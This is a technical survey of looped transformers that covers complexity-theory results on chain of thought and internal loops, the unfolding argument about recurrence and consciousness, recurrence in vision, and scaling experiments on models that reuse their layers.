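| Chain of thought of about log *n* tokens | Problems within TC⁰ |
| Chain of thought proportional to *n* | Every linear-time problem, and none that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomially long chain of thought | Exactly P |
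| About (log *n*)ᵈ rounds of an internal loop, with polynomial padding | Exactly TCᵈ |

Several of the proofs for chain of thought use a simplified form of attention that gives equal weight to all the best matches and none to the rest.

With about log *n* steps each, an internal loop is more powerful than a chain of thought if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The internal loop can compose the permutations in that many rounds, while log *n* written tokens leave the model in TC⁰. This is because one internal round can update the hidden states at every position, whereas one written token adds a single symbol. Sesodia and colleagues credit Xu and Sato (2026) with the same general finding, that looping parallelises better than chain of thought. A longer chain of thought can be more powerful than an internal loop. At polynomial length it reaches all of P, while an internal loop limited to some power of log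 *n* rounds reaches only NC, which most theorists believe is smaller.

That second comparison gives the chain of thought many more steps than the internal loop. An internal loop can match a chain of thought with the same number of steps. Le and colleagues describe a construction by Saunshi and colleagues (2025) in which *m* rounds of looping reproduce *m* steps of chain of thought. However, the construction also needs *m* extra token positions, wider hidden states and more attention heads, so it does not show that depth alone is enough.

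Steps can also move from written reasoning into a loop inside the model. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026), the model runs its shared block *L* times for each token it writes. This divides both the number of tokens and the required context by *L*, compared with the same simulation without looping. At that rate, with *L* = 11, 1,023 sequential steps would take 93 tokens. Zhou and Lu assume that the model starts with the right entries already in its memory, and they do not count the work needed to put them there. They describe written and hidden reasoning as two places to do the same computation. The length of a model's written reasoning therefore need not show how many steps the model has taken.

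When feedback passes through the outside world, what it adds depends on the model's tools. A model that can run programs has access to whatever those programs can compute, even if its own network is very weak.

### Have the separations been proved?

Part of the gap between what a transformer can compute in one pass and in many is proven. A transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, and Turing machines can solve some problems that are provably outside TC⁰. The gap is also proven for transformers with constant precision. A single pass of such a transformer cannot compute majority for inputs of every length, but Zhou and Lu cite a proof by Li and Wang that chain of thought still lets the transformer carry out any computation.

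The rest depends on conjectures. Polynomially long chains of thought can compute more than a single pass can only if TC⁰ differs from P. The permutation example depends on the stronger conjecture that TC⁰ differs from NC¹. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question, so the stronger conjecture was also unproved.

AI systems then settled many old problems in complexity theory within a few months, but the main results do not separate these classes:

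- In October OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, listed in part in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). One shows that randomness adds no power to computers with logarithmic memory. That makes two classes equal, and both of them contain NC¹, so it does not separate NC¹ from anything below it.
- In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP. This means that the permanent, a polynomial in the entries of a matrix, requires circuits of more than polynomial size if their gates can only add and multiply. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), such circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones, and the proof does not provide a technique for separating the traditional classes.
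- Another OpenAI result from November implies that Boolean circuits need slightly more than linear size to check whether all the items in a list are different. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) supplies a formal proof of that step. But a circuit can compare all the pairs of items at once, so the problem is in AC⁰ and cannot separate TC⁰ from a larger class.

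A proof that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ would have to show that, at every fixed depth, some NC¹ problem requires more than polynomially many gates. The lower bounds proved for far simpler circuits are still much weaker than this. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (Nag, 2026) proves that depth-two threshold circuits need nearly *n*³ wires for a problem from a much larger class than NC¹.

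In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow wrote in December that P versus NP was still open and that nobody had a good approach to it. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle whether TC⁰ equals P.

The belief that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ is reasonable, but such beliefs can be wrong. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%.

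### From unlimited inputs to real models

Even if every conjecture were proved, the theorems would not show that a real looped model belongs to a different complexity class. They describe what happens as the input grows without limit, but a real model has a maximum input length. Any task with a maximum input length is in TC⁰, because a large enough lookup table can solve it at a fixed depth.

A real looped transformer may also have a fixed recurrence count. Nanbeige4.2-3B always runs two rounds, so for these theorems it is an ordinary transformer of fixed depth. More generally, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that any procedure that runs a fixed transformer a fixed number of times is still within TC⁰. An internal loop changes the complexity class only if the recurrence count grows with the input.

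Chain of thought comes closer to what the theorems describe because a model can write more tokens for a longer problem. A model with 44 blocks that writes 256,000 tokens can chain up to about 11 million block computations, compared with 44 in a single pass. That is still finite, but the difference is large enough to matter in practice.

Complexity theory gives only a rough guide to how large a network without a loop must be to handle inputs of a given finite size. If each block could carry out one round of pairwise composition, 44 blocks would be enough to compose a list of 2⁴⁴ (about 17.6 trillion) permutations, far more than would fit in any model's input. Fixed depth therefore need not limit a large model on this task in practice. It is more likely to be a limit on tasks with no known parallel method, such as following an arbitrary computer program step by step, where the number of rounds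 grows with the number of steps rather than with its logarithm.

### What training finds

The theorems also show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. He and colleagues tested small transformers, most of them with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 permutations. One task used the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Models that learned to write the result after every permutation solved lists of every length tested. Models trained without a chain of thought succeeded only on short lists, and the length at which they failed increased with the number of layers. When the researchers erased the finished chain of thought from a model that had learned to use one, its accuracy fell to one in 60, the level of guessing. Filler tokens in place of the chain did not help.

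He and colleagues say that no fixed-depth circuit can do better than guessing on this task as the lists grow. That can be true only if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, because otherwise some such circuit would solve the task perfectly. Their experiments fit the prediction but cannot confirm it. Composing 128 permutations in pairs takes seven rounds, so a four-layer network may fail because it is too shallow, or because training did not find a method that would fit in four layers. Tests that erase a model's chain are weaker evidence than tests of models trained without one, because a model that has learned to rely on its chain might fail without it even on a task it could have learned to do in one pass.

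Zhou and Lu conjecture, but have not tested, that learning may be harder for an internal loop than for written reasoning. They point out that ordinary training checks only the tokens a model writes. If the model runs its block many times for each token, training does not check whether the hidden steps in between were right.

Sesodia and colleagues compared training with and without an internal loop. In their task, the model receives the links of a ring of 16 points in scrambled order and must find the point reached after a given number of hops. One model ran a block of four layers eight times. The other had 32 separate layers and about eight times as many parameters. At the learning rate used for the main comparison, the looped model learned the task in all five training runs and the unlooped model in none. At a lower rate, the looped model succeeded in five runs and the unlooped model in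 four. At a still lower rate, each succeeded only once. On a ring of 32 points, with three runs of each model, the looped model learned to make up to six hops in one run but did not get past the first hop in the other two. The unlooped model did not get past the first hop in any run.

The loop made the task easier to learn over a wider range of settings, but it did not let the network compute anything new. The 32-layer network could have done the same computation with eight copies of the looped block, except for the small signals that mark each round.

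## Feedforward copies of recurrent networks, and recurrence in the brain

Unrolling a recurrent network means replacing its loop with one copy of the looped block for each step. This turns any recurrent network into a feedforward one with the same outputs, provided the number of steps is fixed in advance. If every loop has a loop-free copy that behaves the same way, it is unclear why a loop should make a system different in kind. Much of the debate comes from neuroscience and the philosophy of consciousness, because the brain has many loops and two well-known theories tie conscious experience to them.

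### Unrolling, step by step

Suppose a recurrent network has *n* units that all update at the same moments, and it runs for *T* steps. To unroll it:

- Lay out *n* units as layer 0 and set them to the network's starting state.
- Add *n* more units as layer 1. Unit *i* in this layer gets the weights, bias and function of unit *i* in the original, but reads from layer 0.
- Keep adding layers in the same way, each reading from the one before, up to layer *T*.

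Layer 1 holds the state the original would reach after one step, because its units do the same arithmetic on the same numbers. Layer 2 therefore holds the state after two steps, and so on up to *T*. If the original takes in new input at every step, layer *t* receives the input for step *t*. The copy has *n*(*T* + 1) units and no loops. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the method also works for noisy units if each unit's noise is independent of the others'. The copy then reaches every final state with the same probability as the original.

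The copy can be very large. A network of 100 units, each connected to all 100, has 10,000 connections. Its copy over 1,000 steps has 100,100 units and ten million connections. Those connections start with at most 10,000 different weights. Nothing in the copy's design keeps the duplicate weights equal, though, and ordinary training would let them diverge. The copy also stops at step 1,000, while the original can keep running without added parts.

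Under the earlier tests of sameness, the copy differs from the original in design but computes the same function up to step *T*. Whether the mechanism is the same depends on the level of description. Both compute the same numbers in the same order by the same rule. But in the original, the same physical units compute every step and affect their own later states, while in the copy no unit affects its own later state.

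The equivalence does not make feedforward networks the more basic kind. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, point out that a feedforward network is a recurrent network whose feedback connections all have a weight of zero. They add that engineers usually train recurrent networks by unrolling them in software, but a deployed network can reuse its connections, so it needs no physical copies.

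### Two theories that make recurrence essential

After light reaches the eye, signals first sweep upwards through the brain's visual areas, which extract features such as colour and shape. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, this sweep is unconscious, and experience begins when higher areas send signals back to lower ones, which binds the separate features into a single percept. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues conclude in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) that, on this theory, a purely feedforward network would remain unconscious no matter how intelligent it became.

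*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) describes some of the supporting evidence, which comes from recordings in the first visual area of the cortex. When a subject consciously sees a figure against a background, signals returning from higher areas raise the activity there after about 100 milliseconds. The rise is missing under anaesthesia and when a second image follows so quickly that it hides the first (masking). Feedback and conscious vision therefore occur together in these conditions, but that doesn't show that feedback is sufficient for conscious vision. Chandaria and colleagues point out that the brain also has recurrent circuits that nobody associates with consciousness. The theory therefore needs to specify which kind of recurrence matters.

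Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory starts from a measure of how much a system affects itself as a whole. Roughly, one calculates how strongly the system's present state constrains its past and future, then finds the cut between its parts that weakens this constraint the least. The integrated information, φ, is the amount of constraint lost in that cut. In a feedforward network, the first layer takes its input only from outside, so removing any influence of later layers on it changes nothing, and φ is exactly zero.

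A feedforward network of any size has zero integrated information, so on Tononi and Koch's view feedback makes a difference in kind. In *Consciousness* (2014), they accept the consequence that feedforward networks which label images or detect credit card fraud do so unconsciously.

A very small network, on the other hand, can score highly. Chandaria and colleagues reproduce an example with two networks of six on-off units each. One is mostly feedforward and scores 0.48. The other is a highly recurrent lattice and scores 11,452. (These figures are for Φ, a related quantity that adds up the network's whole causal structure, so they are not comparable with values of φ.)

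The two theories can disagree about what counts as a loop. Integrated information theory requires the loop to exist in the physical hardware. An ordinary computer chip running a recurrent program does not have the program's causal structure, so the loop in a looped transformer's code would not be enough. Recurrent processing theory is open to interpretation. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains that the theory fits the view that consciousness depends on computation if one treats recurrence as a feature of the algorithm and not of particular wiring. A loop in software could then count, and arguably so could an unrolled copy with shared weights, since it repeatedly applies the same step to its own earlier results.

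### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues used feedforward copies to attack both theories. Their argument has four premises:

- The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it bases on what people report about their experience.
- For every recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs.
- No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it measures their internal workings.
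- Researchers cannot treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the start, because how the brain produces consciousness is the very thing they want to find out.

Suppose surgeons replace the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the patient still says that the rain sounds like music and gets the same results on every hearing test. If a supporter of either theory accepts that the patient still hears consciously, then recurrence was unnecessary and the theory is false. If the supporter denies it, nothing the patient says or does could ever support that denial, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is unscientific.

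They also make the reverse argument. One can insert a recurrent device with a very high φ into a feedforward network, then add a component that exactly undoes its effect. The network's outputs stay the same, but its φ can be as high as one likes. So if integrated information theory is right, the same behaviour is compatible with no consciousness or with any amount of it.

The second premise holds only with a time limit, because an unrolled copy matches the original exactly but only up to step *T*. Tononi and Koch, who accept the equivalence, also state it only for computations with a maximum number of steps. The limit hardly matters for the argument, since every experiment ends at some point, but it matters a good deal for claims about what recurrent networks can do on inputs of unlimited length.

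Doerig and colleagues think brains are recurrent because an equivalent feedforward brain would need too many neurons to fit inside a skull. Measures related to φ may be good indicators of consciousness in humans, because efficient information processing happens to go along with being awake. But they object to identifying consciousness with the wiring itself.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the unfolding argument rules out too many theories. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) extends it from wiring to programs. Any function that a computer can compute has a shortest program that computes it, and substituting that program for the one a system runs leaves the outputs the same. If a theory of consciousness then implies a different answer about whether the system is conscious, it fails in the same way as under unfolding. A theory that always implies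 the same answer depends only on inputs and outputs, and Hoel calls it trivial because it merely restates the behaviour that should test it. Doerig and colleagues had thought that the argument did not threaten theories based on function, such as the theory that consciousness consists in making information available across the whole brain, but if Hoel is right, it threatens most of them.

Hoel's solution relies on learning. He cites proofs by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues that a static feedforward network cannot stand in for every recurrent network that keeps changing its own connections. The proofs don't show whether recurrence or learning is responsible, but Hoel argues that it is learning. Since a language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, he concludes that such models are not conscious. His conclusion assumes that a correct theory of consciousness exists and that scientists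 can test it in the way he describes.

Other critics, among them Usher (2021) and Tsuchiya and colleagues, have challenged the premises. The argument depends heavily on the fourth. If researchers may use brain activity as evidence, the argument fails, because a recurrent network and its copy differ internally. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answered some of the critics by examining the foundations of integrated information theory, which takes its axioms from people's reports of their own experience. They argue that if consciousness can vary while every report stays the same, nobody can trust those reports, and the theory undermines its own axioms.

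Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, distinguish equal behaviour at a system's boundary from equal mechanism. In earlier work they had defined a system's internal states purely by future behaviour. Two states *x* and *y* are the same if, for every possible sequence *w* of later inputs,

*b*ₓ(*w*) = *b*ᵧ(*w*)

where *b* is the output that the system would then give. Consider a device that reads a stream of ones and zeros and reports whether it has seen an odd number of ones. A recurrent version needs to remember only one bit. A lookup table might list every possible history separately. But all the histories with an odd number of ones lead to the same future behaviour, and so do all those with an even number, so under this definition the table shrinks to two states and is equivalent to the recurrent device.

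Kanai and Ma now consider that definition incomplete. Their new comparison also covers what happens inside a system when someone disturbs one of its parts, for example by interrupting a feedback loop halfway through. Two systems have the same mechanism only if they respond alike to all such interventions, and a recurrent network and its unrolled copy generally don't. Kanai and Ma leave the question of which interventions matter for consciousness to particular theories, so their framework is compatible with the claim that recurrence is essential but doesn't support it.

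### An exact pair

He, Wu and colleagues constructed two four-unit systems to show that the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms. In the recurrent system, each unit takes input from the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. The units are noisy and follow this rule 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The input is the state of unit 1, and the output is its state two steps later.

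Without noise, the output would always equal the input. At the second step, unit 1 computes whether an odd number of units 2, 3 and 4 are on. Each of those units has just computed the same thing for the three units other than itself. Across their three calculations, unit 1's starting state is counted three times and every other unit's is counted twice. Counting a state twice doesn't change whether the total is odd or even, so the result is unit 1's starting state. With noise, any of the four calculations can go wrong, and the output is right when an even number of them do, which happens 57.8% of the time.

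The other system is a feedforward chain. Unit 2 copies unit 1, unit 3 copies unit 2 and unit 4 copies unit 3, each with a reliability of about 69.7%. The output is the state of unit 3 after two steps. It equals the input if both copies along the way are right or both are wrong, which again happens 57.8% of the time. The two systems match in this way from all sixteen starting states. Yet φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. (The maximum for four units is 1.21 bits.)

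Setting the input and reading the output after two steps cannot distinguish the recurrent network from the feedforward chain, however many trials are run, but recording a single interior unit can. He, Wu and colleagues calculate that recording one such unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, and that recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. The match also depends on the delay. Reading the chain one unit earlier after one step, or one unit later after three steps, gives different probabilities from those of the recurrent network.

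He, Wu and colleagues conclude that the unfolding argument shows only that behaviour cannot distinguish between two implementations, and that other evidence still can. That is enough for testing a claim that feedback has changed a network's mechanism, because an experimenter can look inside the network. It doesn't settle the dispute about consciousness, because the third premise of Doerig and colleagues already allows that internal measurements can distinguish the systems. The dispute is about whether such a measurement could ever show which of them is conscious.

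Their results also suggest caution about using φ to measure how different two systems are. If all four units in the recurrent network have a reliability of about 82%, φ is 1.13 bits. If one unit becomes less reliable, however slightly, φ drops to about 0.33 bits. This happens because the cut is chosen by the damage per severed connection, but φ is the total damage, so a tiny change can switch the choice to a quite different cut. Missing data are also a problem, since researchers who study brains record only a small fraction of the neurons. Even when only one of the four units is unrecorded, the same one-step recordings can be compatible with any φ from zero to about one bit.

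Recurrent networks of the same design can differ in mechanism too. He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 of them to track whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then copied the activity of small groups of hidden units from one run to another to find the smallest group that carried the answer at least 90% of the time. That group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

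### Recurrence in language models

Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, lists lack of recurrence as one of six possible reasons to deny that language models are conscious. Transformers are almost entirely feedforward, and he says part of the worry is about memory, because feedforward systems lack internal states that persist over time. He gives three responses. Language models have a limited form of recurrence, because they take their past outputs as input. Some kinds of consciousness may not need memory and could be feedforward. And some language models are recurrent, as most were only a few years before the paper.

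Chalmers thought it reasonable, on mainstream assumptions, to put the chance that consciousness requires recurrent processing at one in three or more. He suggested the same figure for each of five other requirements: biology, sensory grounding, models of oneself, a global workspace and unified agency. If the six requirements were independent, the probability that a system lacking all of them is conscious would be at most (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. He noted that they are not independent and warned against taking the numbers too seriously. He expected most of these obstacles, including the lack of recurrence, to be temporary.

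Looped transformers have since made the objection harder to apply. Nanbeige4.2-3B loops through its 22 blocks twice. A feedforward copy with 44 blocks gives the same outputs, so it is hard to believe that this loop alone could determine whether the model is conscious. Supporters of integrated information theory would assess the chip, which is the same in either case. Supporters of recurrent processing theory would have to say whether repeating a block twice is the kind of feedback they mean. Such choices matter a lot in Chandaria and colleagues' illustrative assessments of current language models, where the probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theories one favours and how one reads the evidence.

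### Recurrence in vision

Primate vision uses recurrence, and Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte review three kinds of evidence for it. First, neurons form cycles within local circuits, and most connections between visual areas run in both directions. Second, the timing of neural responses shows signs of recurrent processing. Third, experimenters can disrupt perception by intervening in a visual area when signals return to it, which is the most direct evidence that those signals affect perception. It is less clear why the brain uses recurrence, because when the review appeared, feedforward networks matched or exceeded human accuracy on some visual tasks and were among the best predictors of neural activity.

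Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argue that recurrence is a better way to see under real constraints, and not just an aid, such as a way to direct attention, to a mainly feedforward process. They call a network realistic if it fits the available hardware, whether in a skull or a smartphone, and finishes in the available time. Some recurrent networks remain realistic when unrolled into feedforward ones, but others become too deep or need too many connections, so their feedforward replacements are possible only in theory.

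A recurrent network can also stop early, once its confidence passes a threshold. In an experiment by Spoerer and colleagues that van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe, a recurrent network that classified images this way finished quickly on many images and took longer on hard ones. The researchers compared it with three feedforward networks of different sizes, adjusting the threshold to match each one's computation on average. The recurrent network was about as accurate as each of them. It could therefore replace all three, but recurrence did not improve accuracy for a given amount of computation.

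Residual networks are very deep feedforward networks for image recognition, with connections that skip over layers. Liao and Poggio showed that they become equivalent to recurrent networks if certain weights are made identical. Networks trained under that constraint performed about as well as ordinary residual networks, with far fewer parameters. For this task, repeating the same step seems to provide much of the benefit of depth. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte caution that repetition can't replace depth in every network, because some computations don't benefit from repeating a step.

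In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) call it a myth that some tasks require recurrence. Any recurrent network that runs for a finite time has a feedforward equivalent, so they see no difference in what the two can compute. They add that when a feedforward network fails at a task, this shows only that the particular network failed, given its data and training. They accept that recurrence saves memory, neurons and energy, but regard these as differences of implementation. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept the same mathematics but disagree with Wichmann and Geirhos about whether a feedforward copy that no brain could contain is relevant to explaining how brains see.

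Wichmann and Geirhos also doubt that recurrence is the main thing missing from artificial vision. In one of their experiments, people and networks classified images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern to limit the influence of feedback. They still classified the images almost entirely by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, showed a texture bias of 57% to 83%. If the human preference for shape came from feedback, masking should have weakened it. Feedback begins to affect the visual cortex after about 100 milliseconds, however, and the mask came only after 200, so the test is not decisive. But some later networks relied more on shape after a change in training alone.

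## Experiments with language models that reuse their own layers

Unrolling a looped transformer gives a deeper, ordinary transformer with the same outputs. The layers of an ordinary transformer normally learn different parameters during training, whereas the rounds of a loop all use the same ones. Experiments with trained models can therefore show what a language model gains or loses by reusing its layers.

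Most looped language models have a few input layers that process the tokens, a shared block that runs *r* times, where *r* is the recurrence count, and a few output layers that turn the result into a prediction. Before each round, many models mix the output of the input layers back into the hidden state, so that the block keeps receiving the original text. When Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) left this step out in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, their test model finished training with a loss of 7.40, compared with 2.79 with the step included.

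### What to hold equal

At a given width, a looped model can match an ordinary one in parameters or in depth, but not in both. Schwethelm and colleagues calculate what this means for models of one particular width:

| Model | Distinct layers | Layer computations per token | Parameters | Calculations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 20 | 1,136 million | 3.1 billion |
| Looped eight times, equal depth | 6 | 20 | 350 million | 3.3 billion |
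| Looped eight times, equal parameters | 20 | 132 | 1,146 million | 20.0 billion |

Comparing models with the same number of parameters shows whether running a block again improves a network that has to fit into a fixed amount of memory. This comparison comes closest to switching a loop on and off. But the looped model in the last row does more than six times as much computation per token as the ordinary one, and the extra computation alone may explain any gain. Le and colleagues describe a small example, MobileLLM, a model for phones with 125 million parameters and 30 layers. Running every layer twice raised its average score on common-sense questions from 46.3% to 47.0%. On an iPhone 13, the looped model took 16.0 milliseconds per run, compared with 15.6 for the original and 29.0 for a model with 60 separate layers.

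At equal depth, both models carry out the same number of layer computations in sequence, but the looped one has fewer parameters. The comparison therefore measures how much performance is lost by sharing parameters between layers. The ordinary model could essentially copy the looped one by giving some of its layers identical parameters, so if the looped model does better, it must be because training finds better parameters for it.

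A developer would compare the designs at equal compute. Each design gets the same total number of training calculations, uses the width and amount of training text that suit it best, and is judged by how well it predicts text.

Whether reusing layers lowers a model's loss can depend on what the model is compared with. Le and colleagues contrast RINS, a design that adds depth by repeating an early block, with experiments in which Schwethelm and colleagues replaced distinct layers with shared ones. RINS reached a lower loss than its baseline at larger compute budgets, while the shared layers raised the loss.

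### The worth of another round

Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 models, 29 at each recurrence count of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The count is the number of times a model runs its shared block of layers, so a model with a count of 1 is an ordinary transformer. Every model performed 20 layer computations per token. In the looped models, two of these came from input layers, two from output layers and sixteen from the shared block, which had eight layers run twice, four layers run four times or two layers run eight times. The models varied in width and were trained at six training budgets, the largest about fifty times the smallest.

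One formula describes the loss of all these models:

*L* = *E* + *A* · (*N*ₒₙ꜀ₑ + *r*^φ · *N*ᵣₑ꜀)^(−α) + *B* · *D*^(−β)

*N*ₒₙ꜀ₑ is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, *N*ᵣₑ꜀ is the number in the shared block, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is a floor that scaling cannot remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. For an ordinary model, *r* is 1, so the bracket equals the parameter count.

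The exponent φ measures how much repeating a block reduces the loss. It would be 1 if running a block four times reduced the loss as much as having four separate blocks, and 0 if the extra rounds did not reduce it at all. The fitted value is 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

Four rounds therefore make the shared block equivalent to one with 4^0.46, or about 1.9, times as many parameters, and eight rounds make it equivalent to one with about 2.6 times as many. Each round takes the same amount of computation, but later rounds add less. The second adds the equivalent of 0.38 of a block, the third and fourth together add 0.51, and the next four together add 0.71.

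For example, an ordinary model with a billion parameters in 20 layers has 50 million per layer. The looped version with four rounds has eight distinct layers with 400 million parameters, or about 410 million including the small layer that mixes the input back in. Four of the eight layers run once and count as one layer each. The other four run four times but count as 1.9 layers each, for a total of about 11.6 layers, or 580 million parameters. The looped model should therefore predict text as well as an ordinary 580-million-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens. But it performs 20 layer computations per token, so it takes as much computation to train as the billion-parameter model. These comparisons are calculated from the fitted formula rather than measured on three trained models.

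At equal training compute, the ordinary transformers had the lowest loss at all six budgets. The looped models' loss was 0.03 to 0.06 higher with two rounds, 0.05 to 0.08 higher with four and 0.09 to 0.12 higher with eight. A gap of 0.06 means a model typically gives the correct next token about 6% less probability. To test whether a larger budget would close the gap, Schwethelm and colleagues trained one ordinary model and one four-round model with about twenty times the compute of their largest earlier runs. The looped model's loss was still 0.061 higher.

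The exponent φ depends on how developers build and train the loop. Backpropagation normally runs through every round, but a common shortcut runs it through only the later ones, which saved about 30% of the training computation per token in these experiments. Using the saved computation to train on more text lowered the loss, but φ also fell, to 0.38. The extra text had improved the models, while each round had become less useful, probably because the early rounds no longer received an accurate training signal.

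Hyperconnections had the opposite effect. They let the model carry two versions of the hidden state from round to round and learn how to mix them. The loss fell and φ rose to 0.65, which means a block run for four rounds performed about as well as one with 2.5 times as many parameters. Some two-round models matched or beat the ordinary ones, but the ordinary models had no hyperconnections and might also have improved with them.

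### One formula for both designs

Under the scaling-law test, two networks are the same kind of system if one set of constants fits both. Looped and ordinary transformers fail this test if only the number of parameters counts. Setting φ to 0 in the formula leaves 1.4% of the variation in loss unexplained, compared with 0.3% for the best fit. They also fail if each round counts as a full set of new layers, since setting φ to 1 leaves 4.5% unexplained. (These percentages are all small because most of the variation comes from the training budget.)

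With φ at 0.46, a single formula with six constants fits the 116 models almost as well as four separate formulas with five constants each. In terms of average loss, a looped transformer behaves like an ordinary one of intermediate size, and its feedback can be converted into an equivalent number of parameters.

This agreement is partly built in, because φ is meant to absorb the difference between the designs. But a single value of φ was not guaranteed to fit all three recurrence counts and six budgets. Fitting the smaller and larger budgets separately gave φ values of 0.44 and 0.49. Repeating the experiment with depths of 18 and 24 layers and pooling all 240 runs gave 0.47.

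The other constants are less reliable. When Schwethelm and colleagues fitted only the four smaller budgets, φ hardly changed, but α rose from 0.20 to 0.27 and *E* from 1.57 to 1.85. Anyone who fitted a separate scaling law to each of two designs could mistake such drift for a real difference between the designs.

### Reasoning and factual knowledge

Two models with a similar average loss can have different strengths. Saunshi and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary 24-layer transformer with a 12-layer block run twice, both trained on 250 billion tokens. Le and colleagues report that the looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but had a worse perplexity (7.90 against 7.40). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, *e*ᴸ, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. These perplexities correspond to a loss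 gap of about 0.065, close to what Schwethelm and colleagues found for two rounds.

The ordinary model had twice as many distinct layers and could have represented the same computation. Sharing parameters seems to have led training to a solution that was better for word problems and worse for text in general. If so, feedback affected what the network learned without changing what it could compute.

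But the five-point advantage is the best of four results. Saunshi and colleagues also reached 24 layer computations with eight, six and four distinct layers. These models scored 0.9 points lower, 0.5 points higher and 4.5 points lower than the ordinary model on the word problems. Averaged over all four designs, looping made almost no difference. However, all four beat shallower ordinary models with the same number of distinct layers. The evidence that extra depth helps with word problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that a loop is better than separate layers.

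Bae and colleagues (2025) found a weaker version of the same split between accuracy and loss. Compared with an ordinary model given the same training compute, a model that ran a block twice scored 0.3 percentage points higher on average across a set of standard tests, but its loss was also higher (2.808 versus 2.782).

Schwethelm and colleagues tested their models on four groups of tasks by measuring the loss on the correct answers. On factual questions without any reference text, the ordinary transformers did best at every budget, and φ was 0.58. When a passage in the prompt contained the answer, φ was 0.71, and models with two or four rounds did about as well as the ordinary ones. Looping therefore hurt performance less when the answer was in the prompt than when the model had to recall it from training. On word problems and simple reasoning tasks, the models differed no more than training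 runs with different random seeds did. These experiments neither confirm nor refute the reasoning advantage. Even the largest used only 47 billion training tokens, less than a fifth as many as in the study by Saunshi and colleagues.

A likely explanation for the split is that a model has to store facts in its parameters, and another round adds no parameters. Reasoning requires intermediate results that depend on one another, and another round lets the model compute one more. Testing this explanation requires a model that can run for different numbers of rounds with the same parameters.

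### Inkling 2 Mini and its variable-loop variant

The company Thinking Machines released such a model in November 2026, together with Inkling 2 Mini, a looped model small enough for a laptop. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first six and the last six run once and the middle twelve run three times, for 48 layer computations per token. The model has 26.4 billion parameters but uses only 3.4 billion of them per token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which selects a few of its many small feedforward networks for each token.

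The company also trained a version without loops. Constantin reports that this version took 7.5% less computation to train but needed 140% more in use to match the looped one. In an outside test, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), the looped model equals Qwen3.8 27B, an unrelated model from Alibaba, on a broad index of abilities. The looped model uses about a fifth as many parameters per token, counting repeated uses, but writes 38% more tokens. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what the loop contributes.

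The variable-loop variant provides a better experiment. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports the variant's performance with different numbers of rounds. Its "no-CoT time horizon" (CoT stands for chain of thought) rose from 16 seconds with one round to 37 seconds with three.

These are human seconds. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, define the horizon as the time a person typically needs for a task that the model gets right half the time without writing out any reasoning. They give the model many questions, prevent it from writing anything before its answer, and fit a curve to its success rate:

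*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the value of *t* at which the success rate is one half. The human times assume the person has a calculator, paper and pencil. Some come from trials with people, and a language model estimated the others.

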